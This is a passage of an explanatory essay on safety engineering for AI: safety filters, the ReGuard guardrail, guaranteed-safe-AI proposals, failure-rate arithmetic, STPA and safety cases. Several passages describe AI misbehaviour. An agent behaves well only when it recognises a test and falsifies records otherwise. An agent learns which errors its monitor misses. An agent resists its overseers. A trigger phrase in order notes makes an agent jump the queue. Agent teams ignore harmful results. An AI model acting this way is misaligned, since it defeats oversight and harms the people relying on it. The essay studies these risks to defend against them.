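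These calculations assume that the filter knows where the car is. A position reading half a second old overstates the car's gap by 10 metres, twice its margin. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, says that a filter needs up-to-date state estimates with justified uncertainty bounds, corrective actions that the machine can perform, and a fallback if the calculation fails.

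The car is also unusually simple because two numbers describe it. With 100 grid points for each quantity, a table of $V$ has 10,000 entries for the car and a trillion for a system with six quantities. *Safety with Agency* (2025), which develops a filter for assisting racing drivers, notes that filters are hard to compute for systems with many dimensions and complex dynamics. Bajcsy and Fisac report that engineers increasingly train neural networks to approximate the value function instead. This makes larger problems manageable, but an approximation can be wrong about which states are safe.

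Other people make the calculation harder. Control theorists usually treat them as opponents in a game who may choose the most dangerous action within stated bounds. These bounds are part of the operational design domain, the conditions under which the designers claim that the system is safe. In aircraft collision avoidance, for example, they limit the thrust and angle of attack that the other pilot is assumed to use. Bounds that are too wide make a filter overcautious, but if they are too narrow, somebody may exceed them and the safety guarantee no longer holds.

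### From traffic to conversation

Control engineers have begun to offer these tools to AI developers. In the plenary lecture *Control for A.I. Safety*, Pappas (2025), who co-edited the control road map, proposed safety filters for robots and vehicles that run on language models. Pappas cited as reasons the models' error rates, hallucinations, and jailbreaking, in which users word requests to get around a model's restrictions. The failures in this proposal are still mostly physical, so an engineer can measure the distance to them much as in the braking example.

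Bajcsy and Fisac want to extend safety filters to conversation. They describe a child who asks a chatbot for help preparing food. The chatbot says to take a bowl, and a few steps later the child puts a metal bowl in the microwave. The advice did no harm at the time but led towards harm, so a filter should have changed it to "take a microwave-safe bowl".

They define safety as the continued satisfaction of a person's critical needs, and they separate needs from values. Values go into the objective that the AI system maximises, and needs become hard constraints. An objective allows trade-offs. If "quick popcorn" and "no kitchen fire" both contribute to one score, enough convenience can outweigh a small risk of fire. A constraint rules out the fire first, and the system then pursues convenience with the remaining options.

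The mathematics is similar to that of the car. The state is now $z$, the AI system's internal representation of the conversation, and $\ell(z)$ measures how far that state is from failure. The value function becomes

$$V(z_0) = \max_{\pi^{AI}}\, \min_{\pi^{H}}\, \min_{t \ge 0}\, \ell(z_t).$$

The AI policy $\pi^{AI}$ chooses words that keep the conversation away from failure, while an imaginary opponent $\pi^{H}$ chooses the most harmful reaction from the person that the designers consider plausible. According to Bajcsy and Fisac's theorem, if the conversation starts in a state that passes the monitor's check and the person stays within the assumed bounds, the filtered system never enters the failure set, whatever the underlying AI model outputs.

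This should interest safety researchers, because nobody has to establish that the model is aligned. But the AI system itself infers the theorem's failure set, which contains the internal states in which the system judges that a need may have gone unmet. Bajcsy and Fisac give the example of a chatbot that makes a racist remark and can't detect the effect on the user. The theorem could hold throughout such a conversation. Bajcsy and Fisac also expect that learned components will allow only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, which leaves room for rare but catastrophic failures.

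### A guardrail that learned to recover

Most guardrails for language models classify outputs as harmful or harmless and block the harmful ones. Blocking an output is a poor fallback when a car is heading towards an obstacle. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland, Bajcsy, Fisac and colleagues (2025) therefore trained ReGuard, a small one-billion-parameter language model, to act as both monitor and fallback. It learned by reinforcement learning in simulators, where the training signal was the distance to an actual failure rather than someone's opinion of the text.

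In the driving simulation, the guardrail reads a written description of the car's position and the obstacles, then picks a steering command. The researchers compared it with a filter that knew the simulator's exact state, general-purpose language models simply told to keep the car safe, and "myopic" models trained to choose actions rated as safe. The ratings came from the filter in one myopic version and from a language model in the other.

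| What steered the car | Reached the goal | Crashed or left the road |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with exact knowledge | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Myopic model, ratings from that filter | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Myopic model, ratings from a language model | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The two myopic models show how much the source of the training signal matters. With nearly perfect ratings, the simpler method did slightly better than ReGuard, but such ratings would rarely be available in practice. The comparison with GPT-5 is less informative because the researchers used its lowest reasoning setting and newer models may do better.

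ReGuard overestimates its fallback's ability to recover. It correctly identified 99% of the actions from which the fallback could still recover, but only 56% of those from which it couldn't. For a safety device, mistaking an unrecoverable action for a recoverable one is worse than the reverse.

Pandya and colleagues also used ReGuard as a filter on other language models, which drove until it intervened. They compared it with a version of LlamaGuard, a well-known guardrail, that they had retrained to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. LlamaGuard had the lowest failure rate, but only because it ended the simulation when it detected danger, and no more cars reached the goal than without it. Giving it a good recovery policy barely helped. In the braking example, a monitor that looks one second ahead would not predict a collision at 45 metres, because the car is still 25 metres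 from the queue a second later, and by the time it did predict one, braking couldn't prevent it.

The shopping simulation has the same structure without any physics. An assistant has to bring a basket below a $50 budget and can remove at most five items before checkout. Suppose the basket holds five items at $20 and five at $8. Removing the five expensive items leaves $40. If the assistant removes one $8 item first, the lowest total it can reach is $52, so it can no longer meet the budget, even though it has four removals left and hasn't paid yet. ReGuard succeeded from seven of the eight starting baskets, as did GPT-4o without any special training. The one-billion-parameter model without special training succeeded from five. Eight baskets are too few to show much, but GPT-4o's result suggests that a general model may already handle familiar tasks.

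In the last simulation, ReGuard gave written advice to a driver played by another language model. The researchers had put the correct steering action in ReGuard's prompt, so this tested only how well it could persuade the driver. When ReGuard gave advice only if it judged the driver's intended action unsafe, the share of successful trips rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. For a driver who followed only urgent-sounding advice, it rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. ReGuard learned to stress the danger to this driver and write its instruction in capitals. That is useful near an obstacle, but a safety researcher might worry about a system that learns how alarmed each person has to be before obeying. Bajcsy and Fisac had themselves warned that others could misuse such long-range planning to manipulate people.

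Pandya and colleagues name two limitations of the method. It needs a simulator that reliably shows which outcomes are unsafe, and each guardrail is trained for one fixed definition of safety, so a user with a different budget or different needs may require a new guardrail.

### Proving safety before use

ReGuard's evidence is a set of test drives, but some researchers want proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of sufficiently dangerous systems should have to provide quantitative safety guarantees. Tests can reveal a dangerous behaviour but can't show that none remains. The paper points out that OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

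Their proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that anyone can check. A control engineer has already done this for the car, with the braking equation as the world model, the condition $d \ge 0$ as the safety specification and the calculation of $V$ as the verification.

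Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each component. World models range from none at all, through learned simulators that nobody can inspect, to models verified against the laws of physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to a complete description of everything people want. The researchers don't think every application needs the top level, and they expect engineers to mix levels, using a precise model of a robot's sensors and a much looser one of the people around it.

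A specification in their sense differs from an ordinary reward because a system must be able to satisfy it completely. Wiener's bottle factory could always try to produce more, but it could fully comply with a rule to store no more than 10,000 bottles. Once it complies, it gains nothing by optimising further.

Even a perfect verifier would have limits. In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) define a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, and a trusted system as one that people assume to be safe. They prove that no system can be both safe and trusted and also match or exceed human ability in every case. This is less of a problem for a safety filter, which is allowed to refuse an action it can't show to be safe. Engineers already accept that a filter will sometimes stop a car unnecessarily.

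### A failure set that nobody can write down

The condition $d \ge 0$ is easy to write because a collision is easy to define. Dalrymple and colleagues contrast this condition with a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm. An easily measured substitute may stop tracking harm once a system optimises for it, as in the late-orders example.

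Physical systems have a milder version of the same problem. In a talk on safety engineering, Dietterich (2025) says engineered systems are robust to known hazards but vulnerable to new ones. For example, the car's filter will stop it before every queue but won't protect it from a battery fire.

Bajcsy and Fisac reply that nobody has to write the whole set by hand. Designers can encode rules that society has agreed on, such as a ban on certain content, and users can state needs such as an allergy. The AI system might infer other needs from a person's behaviour or draw on its own common sense. As evidence of this common sense, they show GPT-4 recognising from a picture that a metal bowl in a microwave is dangerous, though they call this anecdotal. But a model that doesn't recognise a hazard when it gives advice may not recognise it when it checks that advice either.

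Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the guaranteed-safety proposal, would specify what a system may do instead of what it must not do. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, he describes a DNA synthesis machine that makes only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. Nobody then has to define "dangerous sequence" in a form that a computer can apply, but researchers must wait for the board's approval whenever they want a sequence that isn't on the list. That restriction seems reasonable for DNA synthesis, but a chatbot limited to approved sentences would be almost useless.

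It can also help to define failure for the whole system. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that engineers can't say formally what it means to detect a pedestrian correctly in every image, but they can say that the car must not hit one. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) likewise argues that engineers should assure the safe use of AI, not "safe AI". The engineers in the metal-parts factory don't need to define a good schedule to forbid any schedule that sends a part to a machine that can't hold it. They would still need another way to make the agent's schedules good, so most of the alignment problem would remain in the objective.

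### A model that is wrong

If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs 50 metres to stop. The proof is valid only for a dry road, where the car can brake at 5. The filter still uses that figure, so it will brake at 41 metres as before, and the car will hit the queue at about 8.5 metres per second.

Critics of guaranteed safety think this problem makes the proposal unworkable for most uses of advanced AI. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says the three components only shift the problem, because developers now have to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather they spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that engineers have known about such limits for decades and that people should be very sceptical of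 claims about strong guarantees in the near term.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that an AI system can seize control only if it can plan reliably, which it couldn't do if accurate world models were impossible. This shows that a good enough model could exist, but not that people could obtain one in a form they can inspect, which the guarantee requires.

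Nora Ammann, another co-author, gives a more practical reply in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*: a model doesn't need to be exact if its errors are on the safe side. Engineers routinely build models this way. For the car, the engineer can assume only that braking is at least 4 metres per second squared. The filter then brakes 50 metres from the queue and works in both kinds of weather, though the car stops 10 metres early on a dry road.

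Human behavior is harder to bound than a car's braking. One commenter on Ammann's post asked how anyone would produce such a cautious model of human psychology. In the metal bowl example, if the designers assume that the child might do anything, no reply is safe, because the child might microwave metal whatever the chatbot says. If they assume that the child will follow the advice, the guarantee holds only if the child does. A useful bound has to lie between these assumptions, but nobody can calculate it the way they can for the wet road. Automated theorem proving has advanced quickly since that exchange, which makes the verifier easier to build but doesn't supply this bound.

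Errors also accumulate. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a proof that covers $n$ steps supports a confidence of

$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.001$, this is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. So it is better to verify a short stretch, observe what happened and verify again, which restores feedback to the design.

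Engineers can also check the model's assumptions while the system runs, and switch to a simpler backup when an assumption fails. Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their paper, called this an excellent idea in a comment on Ammann's post, but said it would be pointless if anyone really believed in the guarantee. That seems too harsh, because the car's guarantee holds only if its brakes work as the model assumes, and a sensor that detects a wet road helps check this.

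In *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) develop such checks for AI systems in general. They note that a controller can change the process it measures, whereas an AI component usually has to accept whatever input arrives, so it is important to check that the input resembles the data from development. If a car's route planner loses its camera data, their design gives it likely hazards based on the last few moments, so that it can plan a realistic stop.

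They also want designers to state in advance which changes should not affect an AI system's behaviour, such as a little sensor noise, and which should, such as a child on the pavement starting to behave differently. They call the first property robustness and the second sensitivity. Their definition of stability is less convincing. It requires that the system's behaviour change no more at each step than at the step before, so a system that drifted by the same amount at every step, forever, would pass.

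Funding has moved towards areas where accurate models are easier to get. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) originally wanted a "gatekeeper" AI that would check other AI agents and provide guarantees like those for nuclear power and aviation. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes a planned £18 million award for the machine learning this required. The agency has since dropped that plan and expects the first applications to be in cybersecurity and microelectronics. ARIA (2025) said in an interview that it made the change partly because AI may transform society sooner than expected and feedback is much faster in information technology. Software also suits the method because a world model of it can be close to exact, although attackers sometimes get in through the hardware.

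### An agent that acts where nobody is measuring

A filter protects only against actions that pass through it and effects that it measures. In the shopping simulation, the margin is the budget minus the basket total. Outside the simulation, an assistant could fill a second basket on another site, and the margin would stay positive while the customer overspent. A control engineer would probably move the measurement to the bank account, since every purchase ends up there. Pandya and colleagues give a bank balance as an example of an outcome that a guardrail should monitor.

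For agents with many ways to act, Omohundro wants a gatekeeper between the AI system and anything it could affect. The system can run any computation, but it has to submit each action with a proof that the action meets the specification, and the gatekeeper blocks any action without a valid proof. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so the gatekeeper can be a simple program that people understand.

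The agent must then have no way to act except through the filter. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware, and suggest building systems up from sensors and chips that reveal tampering. Bajcsy and Fisac likewise say that unauthorised parties must not be able to remove or alter the filter. A robot arm with one command channel can plausibly be isolated in this way. The rescheduling agent is harder to contain if it can also send emails, because a planner who trusts its message may make by hand a change that the filter would have blocked.

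An agent might also look for mistakes in the monitor. Bajcsy and Fisac's theorem covers any behaviour by the underlying model, but only if the monitor is accurate. ReGuard missed 44% of the actions it couldn't recover from. The language models in the experiment drove poorly, but their mistakes were accidental. An agent trying to crash could learn which mistakes the monitor overlooks and make only those, so its failure rate might be much higher than 18.8%. Researchers could measure this by training an opponent to propose actions that the monitor approves but the fallback can't recover from. Bajcsy and Fisac already use a trained opponent to play the person in the conversation, and the same technique could be applied to the agent.

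## Measuring risk and arguing that a system is safe

A safety filter can't protect people if the hardware it runs on has failed without anyone noticing. Functional safety engineers estimate how often that happens, usually for much simpler protective devices. Their main reference is IEC 61508, which combines a disciplined process for finding and removing design errors with a calculation of how often the hardware will fail at random.

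Suppose a furnace in the metal-parts factory has a cut-off that closes the gas valve when the temperature gets too high. The furnace overheats about once in ten years, so the cut-off rarely has to act. If a contact inside it welds shut, nobody will notice until the furnace overheats or a technician tests the cut-off. Engineers call this a dangerous undetected failure.

Let such failures occur at a rate of $\lambda = 10^{-6}$ per hour, or about one in 114 years, and let technicians test the device every $T = 8{,}760$ hours, which is once a year. A device that fails between two tests fails halfway through the interval on average, and stays dead for the other half. The average probability of failure on demand (PFD) is therefore

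$$\text{PFD} \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2} = \frac{10^{-6} \times 8{,}760}{2} \approx 0.0044.$$

A safety integrity level, or SIL, corresponds to a band of such probabilities. The instrument maker PR electronics prints the bands on a poster for its customers:

| Level | Rarely needed: average PFD | Needed often or all the time: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
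| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The furnace cut-off falls in the SIL 2 band. If the furnace overheats once in ten years and the cut-off is not working 0.44% of the time, the cut-off will fail to stop an overheating about once in 2,300 years. An owner who can tolerate one such failure in 1,000 years has enough protection. If the same device guarded a press that operators reach into every few minutes, the right-hand column would apply, and its failure rate would place it only in the SIL 1 band.

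On a real data sheet, Pepperl+Fuchs, which makes industrial sensors and interfaces, lists a module with 26 dangerous undetected failures per billion hours and a PFD of 0.000113 with yearly tests. The formula gives 0.000114. The company adds that one module should use no more than 10% of the SIL 2 band, because the complete safety function also includes other parts. The furnace cut-off would fail that rule, since it uses 44% by itself. Besides a low PFD, a complex module with no backup needs more than 90% of all its failures to be either harmless or detected.

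The factory could install two cut-offs, either of which can close the valve. If they failed independently, the PFD would drop to about 0.000026, which is in the SIL 4 band. But the same heat or the same badly trained technician may disable both. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024), a set of training slides, gives formulas that include a common cause fraction $\beta$, the share of failures that strike both devices together. If repairs are quick and the devices don't detect their own faults, the formula for two devices reduces to roughly

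$$\text{PFD} \approx \frac{\left((1-\beta)\lambda T\right)^2}{3} + \frac{\beta \lambda T}{2}.$$

With $\beta = 5\%$, this comes to 0.00024, about nine times the figure for independent devices. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so adding a third cut-off of the same type would hardly help.

### Why the arithmetic stops at a language model

This calculation doesn't depend on what the furnace is doing when the contact welds shut. The failure comes at a random time, and a test followed by a repair makes the device as good as new. A language model's errors come from how training shaped it, not from its internal numbers wearing out, so similar inputs tend to produce similar errors.

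Suppose the factory's rescheduling agent misjudges the size of a part whenever a customer gives the dimensions in inches. If one order in 10,000 uses inches, the agent looks very reliable. If the factory then wins an American customer and one order in five uses inches, the error rate becomes 2,000 times higher, even though the agent hasn't changed. Any failure rate an engineer had quoted for the agent depended on how often customers used inches.

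Functional safety engineers call this a systematic failure, a category that predates language models and includes bugs in ordinary control software. IEC 61508 deals with systematic failures through the design process, with stricter methods at higher safety integrity levels, and doesn't assign them a rate like the one for the welded contact. It therefore has no formula that would have solved AI developers' problem. Its methods for systematic failures are also hard to apply to a trained model, because they assume a written design that other people can inspect, and a trained model doesn't have one.

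Redundancy also works less well, because a second copy of the agent that checks the first will probably misread inches too. In the formula for two cut-offs, this is like setting $\beta$ close to 1, which raises the PFD back to 0.0044, the figure for a single device. A checker from another developer may help, though two models that learned from much of the same text could still make the same mistakes.

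Finally, people can deliberately look for a model's errors. Suppose a certain phrase in the order notes makes the agent move a job to the front of the queue, and only one ordinary order in a million contains it. A customer who discovers the phrase can use it to jump the queue every time. A furnace, by contrast, does not overheat more often just because someone learns that its cut-off is broken, unless that person sabotages it.

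### What a clean test record is worth

Without a failure rate from the hardware, an engineer can still run the system many times and count failures. Suppose that it fails with probability $p$ in each trial and that $n$ independent trials produce no failures. The chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with the record:

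$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a system completes 300 trials without a failure, the engineer can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1%. With one failure in $n$ trials, the upper bound rises to about $4.7/n$, and the engineer needs about 470 trials to make the same claim. A lower target rate requires more testing. Showing a rate below $10^{-6}$ per hour takes three million hours without a failure, which is 342 years on one machine.

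AI developers have an advantage here because they can run thousands of copies of an agent at once, and might simulate three million schedules in a few days. But the bound holds only if the trials resemble real use. Three million variations on ten old breakdowns contain little more information than the ten breakdowns, and might not include a case such as an order with dimensions in inches.

This argument fails if the agent behaves differently under test. Suppose the rescheduling agent recognises 99% of tests and falsifies nothing in them, but falsifies 1% of its records the rest of the time. It then misbehaves in only one test in 10,000. A thousand tests will show no failures about 90% of the time, and the engineer will then conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.3%. The true rate on the night shift is 1%, more than three times that limit. More tests of the same kind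 would increase the engineer's confidence without correcting the estimate.

Engineers have met this problem before. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only during them, and researchers found the discrepancy by measuring cars on the road. People had written that software deliberately, so investigators could eventually find it in the code, whereas a language model may learn such behaviour in training without anyone wanting it. Checking behaviour in real use still makes sense, though. The factory could check a random sample of real night-shift schedules afterwards, which gives a valid bound as long as the agent can't tell which ones will be sampled.

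### Arguing from thresholds

AI safety researchers usually start from a severe outcome, and rarely from a failure rate. They write a threat scenario, which describes the steps by which an AI system might cause that outcome, and then test whether the system can carry out those steps. If the tests show that it can't, the developer has an argument for going ahead. If it can, the developer has to show that the safeguards are strong enough.

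Companies turn this into policy with capability thresholds. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes them as "if-then" commitments, in which a company takes protective measures chosen in advance if a model reaches a certain capability. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At a "Critical" threshold, it must also have safeguards in place while still developing the model. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject.

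A functional safety engineer would want "sufficiently" quantified. A safety integrity level (SIL) is a number that someone else can check, derived from how often the hazard arises and how much risk the owner will tolerate. A capability threshold indicates how severe the harm could be but not how often it could occur.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) give three reasons for not attempting such numbers for loss of control. There is no established way to break the pathways into steps that can be assigned probabilities, tests of what models tend to do are still immature, and no catastrophic case has ever happened. The lack of a catastrophe is only weak evidence of safety. By the same binomial calculation, ten years without one would rule out, at 95% confidence, only yearly risks above about 26%. Attacks on computer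 systems are easier to quantify because security specialists already have a standard catalogue of attack steps and decades of records, and the organisation SaferAI has built quantitative models of these risks. The two communities therefore differ here mostly in what data they have, since an engineer with no failure records couldn't calculate a SIL either.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra, a model still in development, might meet the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) adds that OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of that type and began to rewrite its safety rules. The threshold worked in that OpenAI acted before release. But OpenAI was also revising the rules just as they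 began to constrain it, which would worry a safety assessor even if the old rules were out of date.

Anthropic, the other leading company, drew a different conclusion that month. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that it published a 186-page report and said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards set out there. The companies were judging different models, so both may have been right. Outsiders have no common scale for comparing the two judgements, whereas two engineers who disagreed about the furnace cut-off could soon find out whether they had used different failure rates or test intervals.

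### STPA, step by step

Threat scenarios cover only the hazards that somebody has thought of. Mylius notes that the companies' published frameworks mention workshops, expert exercises and internal discussion as ways to identify hazards, but describe no systematic method. System safety engineers have several, and AI researchers have shown the most interest in Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It grew out of the work of Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist at MIT who turned to accident research. Leveson treats safety as a control problem in which people and machines impose constraints on a process, and accidents happen when those constraints aren't enforced, even if nothing has broken. The rescheduling agent can illustrate STPA's four stages.

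**Losses and hazards.** The analysts begin with losses, which are outcomes that nobody is willing to accept, such as an injured operator or a wrecked machine. They then look for hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. One hazard is a machine that starts cutting a part it can't hold. The analysts turn this hazard into a constraint that no machine may start unless its clamps fit the part.

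Next they draw the control structure, a single diagram of who controls what that includes both people and software. The planner sets the agent's priorities, and the agent sends schedules to the manufacturing execution system, which instructs the operators and machines. Downward arrows show commands, and upward arrows show feedback, such as fault messages.

**Unsafe control actions.** For every command, the analysts consider four ways in which it could cause a hazard. Take the command "send a new schedule":

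| What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| The command doesn't come | A machine breaks down and parts keep piling up beside it |
| The command itself is unsafe | A heavy shaft goes to a machine whose clamps are too small |
| It comes at the wrong time | The new schedule arrives after the operator has loaded a part for the old one |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | An emergency schedule that skips cleaning stays in force for a week |

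**Loss scenarios.** Finally, they work out why each of these might happen. For example, an operator might change the clamps on a machine and record the change on paper, as the procedure requires. The agent's data still show the old clamps, so it sends the shaft to that machine, although the new clamps can't hold it. The execution system passes on the instruction, and the machine starts. Every component has worked as designed, so a calculation of failure rates would miss this scenario. The remedy might be a sensor on the clamps, or a rule that the operator must confirm which clamps are fitted before the machine starts.

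STPA produces a list of problems to fix or investigate, but it doesn't estimate how often any of them will occur. It can also take a lot of work, though Mylius cites a Google pilot in which two engineers worked on it part-time for five months. They found defects that would probably have led to at least four fewer major incidents if they had been caught at the design stage.

### What STPA found at AI companies

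Mylius applied the method to an AI agent that carries out research inside the company that developed it. Other researchers had already sketched a safety argument for this case. Mylius started from one of 18 hazards, followed up four unsafe actions, and found contributing factors that the sketch had not made explicit. These included technical factors, such as an undiscovered bug, and organisational ones, such as commercial pressure on a safety decision or uncertainty about who had the authority to make it.

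It is harder to say how much credit belongs to STPA, because the sketch was not meant to be exhaustive and no one gave a second group the same amount of time to look for problems without a method. Mylius doesn't claim that STPA is the only systematic approach that could have found these factors. The argument for STPA is that it makes an analyst go through every command in turn, including the dull ones that a workshop of experts might never discuss.

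Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, use Leveson's theory to organise the factors that lead to loss of control. In their account, a system is safe while it stays within its safety constraints, and control is lost when it leaves them. They list the problems AI could introduce in each part of a basic control loop: the controller's decision rule, its model of the process, the process itself, the sensors and actuators, and the delays between them. They also note that an AI system may be both a controller and a controlled process, as the rescheduling agent is.

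Barrett and colleagues define "loss of control" much more broadly than most AI safety researchers do. Their definition includes an overheating furnace that the operator can still switch off. They acknowledge that their framework doesn't address alignment, that they haven't yet extended it to several interacting agents or to systems that improve themselves, and that its use for AI far beyond today's is an open question. Many safety researchers worry most about these cases.

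Carlucci and colleagues examined a generic AI company, reconstructed from public documents, whose coding agents can change the company's own software. They combined STPA with two related methods, one for finding gaps in a written plan and one for studying how normal work drifts. The documents covered technical safeguards at length but included much less about who was responsible for what. Some important decisions had no named owner. One role had the authority to widen the use of a model, but the documents listed no counterpart with the authority to narrow it.

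STPA itself mostly identified delays. Someone may reach the right decision too late for it to matter, as in the earlier example of delayed feedback. The study of drift suggested that safeguards could weaken together, with no single failure, because the same pressures act on all of them and each small relaxation seems reasonable. A functional safety engineer would recognise these shared pressures as a common cause. A model upgrade could similarly weaken the safeguards, but suddenly, because people had adjusted them to the old model.

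These findings are based on what a company has published, and Carlucci and colleagues stress that an owner missing from the published documents may well exist within the company. They haven't confirmed that any of the problems occur in practice, and they decline to rank them because doing so would require records that only the companies have. Other analysts might have drawn the diagram differently. Carlucci and colleagues recommend that companies run the analysis themselves and that regulators consider requiring regular operating figures, with sensitive details going only to a designated auditor.

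STPA came from industries in which the controlled process doesn't resist control. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay by a former risk modeller at the UK's AI Security Institute that shares its title with Leveson's book, argues that AI is special because it can resist. A capable agent can act on any level of the hierarchy that is supposed to control it, including company management, regulators and public debate. An analyst can still draw these influences as arrows in the diagram. But Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that the method for studying drift assumes everyone involved is doing their best under imperfect conditions. That assumption may not hold for an agent that adapts to avoid detection.

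### Hazards between agents

Barrett and colleagues exclude systems with several AI agents, but an experiment from November 2026 suggests that these need their own analysis. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on the same jobs. Each team had one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Anthropic model. One job was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

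It was impossible to meet both of the job's goals. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. According to the task description, a missed case is fatal. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27 people, which brings the average to at least $1,445. Within the budget it could treat only 14, so even a perfect classifier would miss half the cases.

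Teams generally struck this balance in a way that was worse for patients. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the experiment, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. It was 36 points lower with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 1 to 5 points lower with two less capable models. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between teams and single agents. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will do on a new task from testing one agent, or even from testing a team on a different task.

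Shared blind spots can't fully explain why nine copies of a model missed so many cases, because one copy working alone caught far more. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished system, and when they saw a harmful result they more often ignored it, explained it away or treated it as another agent's responsibility. Each programmer wrote its assigned module, but an STPA analyst would say that no controller was responsible for the constraint "catch nearly all sepsis cases".

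Many obvious remedies, including a group chat and having agents review each other's work, were unreliable. The best remedy was to appoint one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the software, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the job. This brought the teams back to about the level of single agents, both on average and in the worst runs. Factories have long had named safety officers for much the same reason.

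The result has limits. Every team consisted of copies of one Anthropic model, and another Claude model judged from the transcripts what the agents had done. The researchers also treat the single agent's choice as the correct one. Since the goals conflicted, someone could argue that the teams were respecting the budget. That argument is hard to defend when patients have a fatal illness, but the safe choice may be less clear in a factory that has to balance late orders against overtime.

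### From oil platforms to AI laboratories

Failure rates, test records and STPA each cover part of the problem, and a safety case combines them. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the rescheduling agent, the top claim might be that its schedules won't injure an operator. Under it would come narrower claims:

- An interlock stops any machine whose clamps don't fit the part (evidence: a SIL calculation and yearly tests).
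- The agent can't change or disable the interlock (evidence: the wiring, and attempts by security testers).
- A bad schedule can't injure anyone in some other way (evidence: an STPA).

Engineers like to confine AI in this way because the argument barely depends on whether the agent is aligned. But the argument is only as strong as its weakest claim, which is probably the third. Mylius argues that a safety case can't give high assurance unless someone has looked for hazards systematically, since it doesn't cover the ones nobody thought of.

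Safety cases became prominent in Britain after the explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. The public inquiry recommended requiring operators to show the regulator, in writing, that their platforms were safe. Until then, following detailed rules had largely been enough. However, in 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. An official review found that the people preparing the case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had treated the work as paperwork.

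AI researchers began proposing safety cases for advanced models in about 2024. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) went further and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity nobody has seen before.

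According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 published by the Chinese financial news service Wallstreetcn, OpenAI's guidelines have a second team member look for holes in the argument and write a dissent, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The dissent seems a good precaution against what happened with the Nimrod, provided its author's career doesn't depend on the training run.

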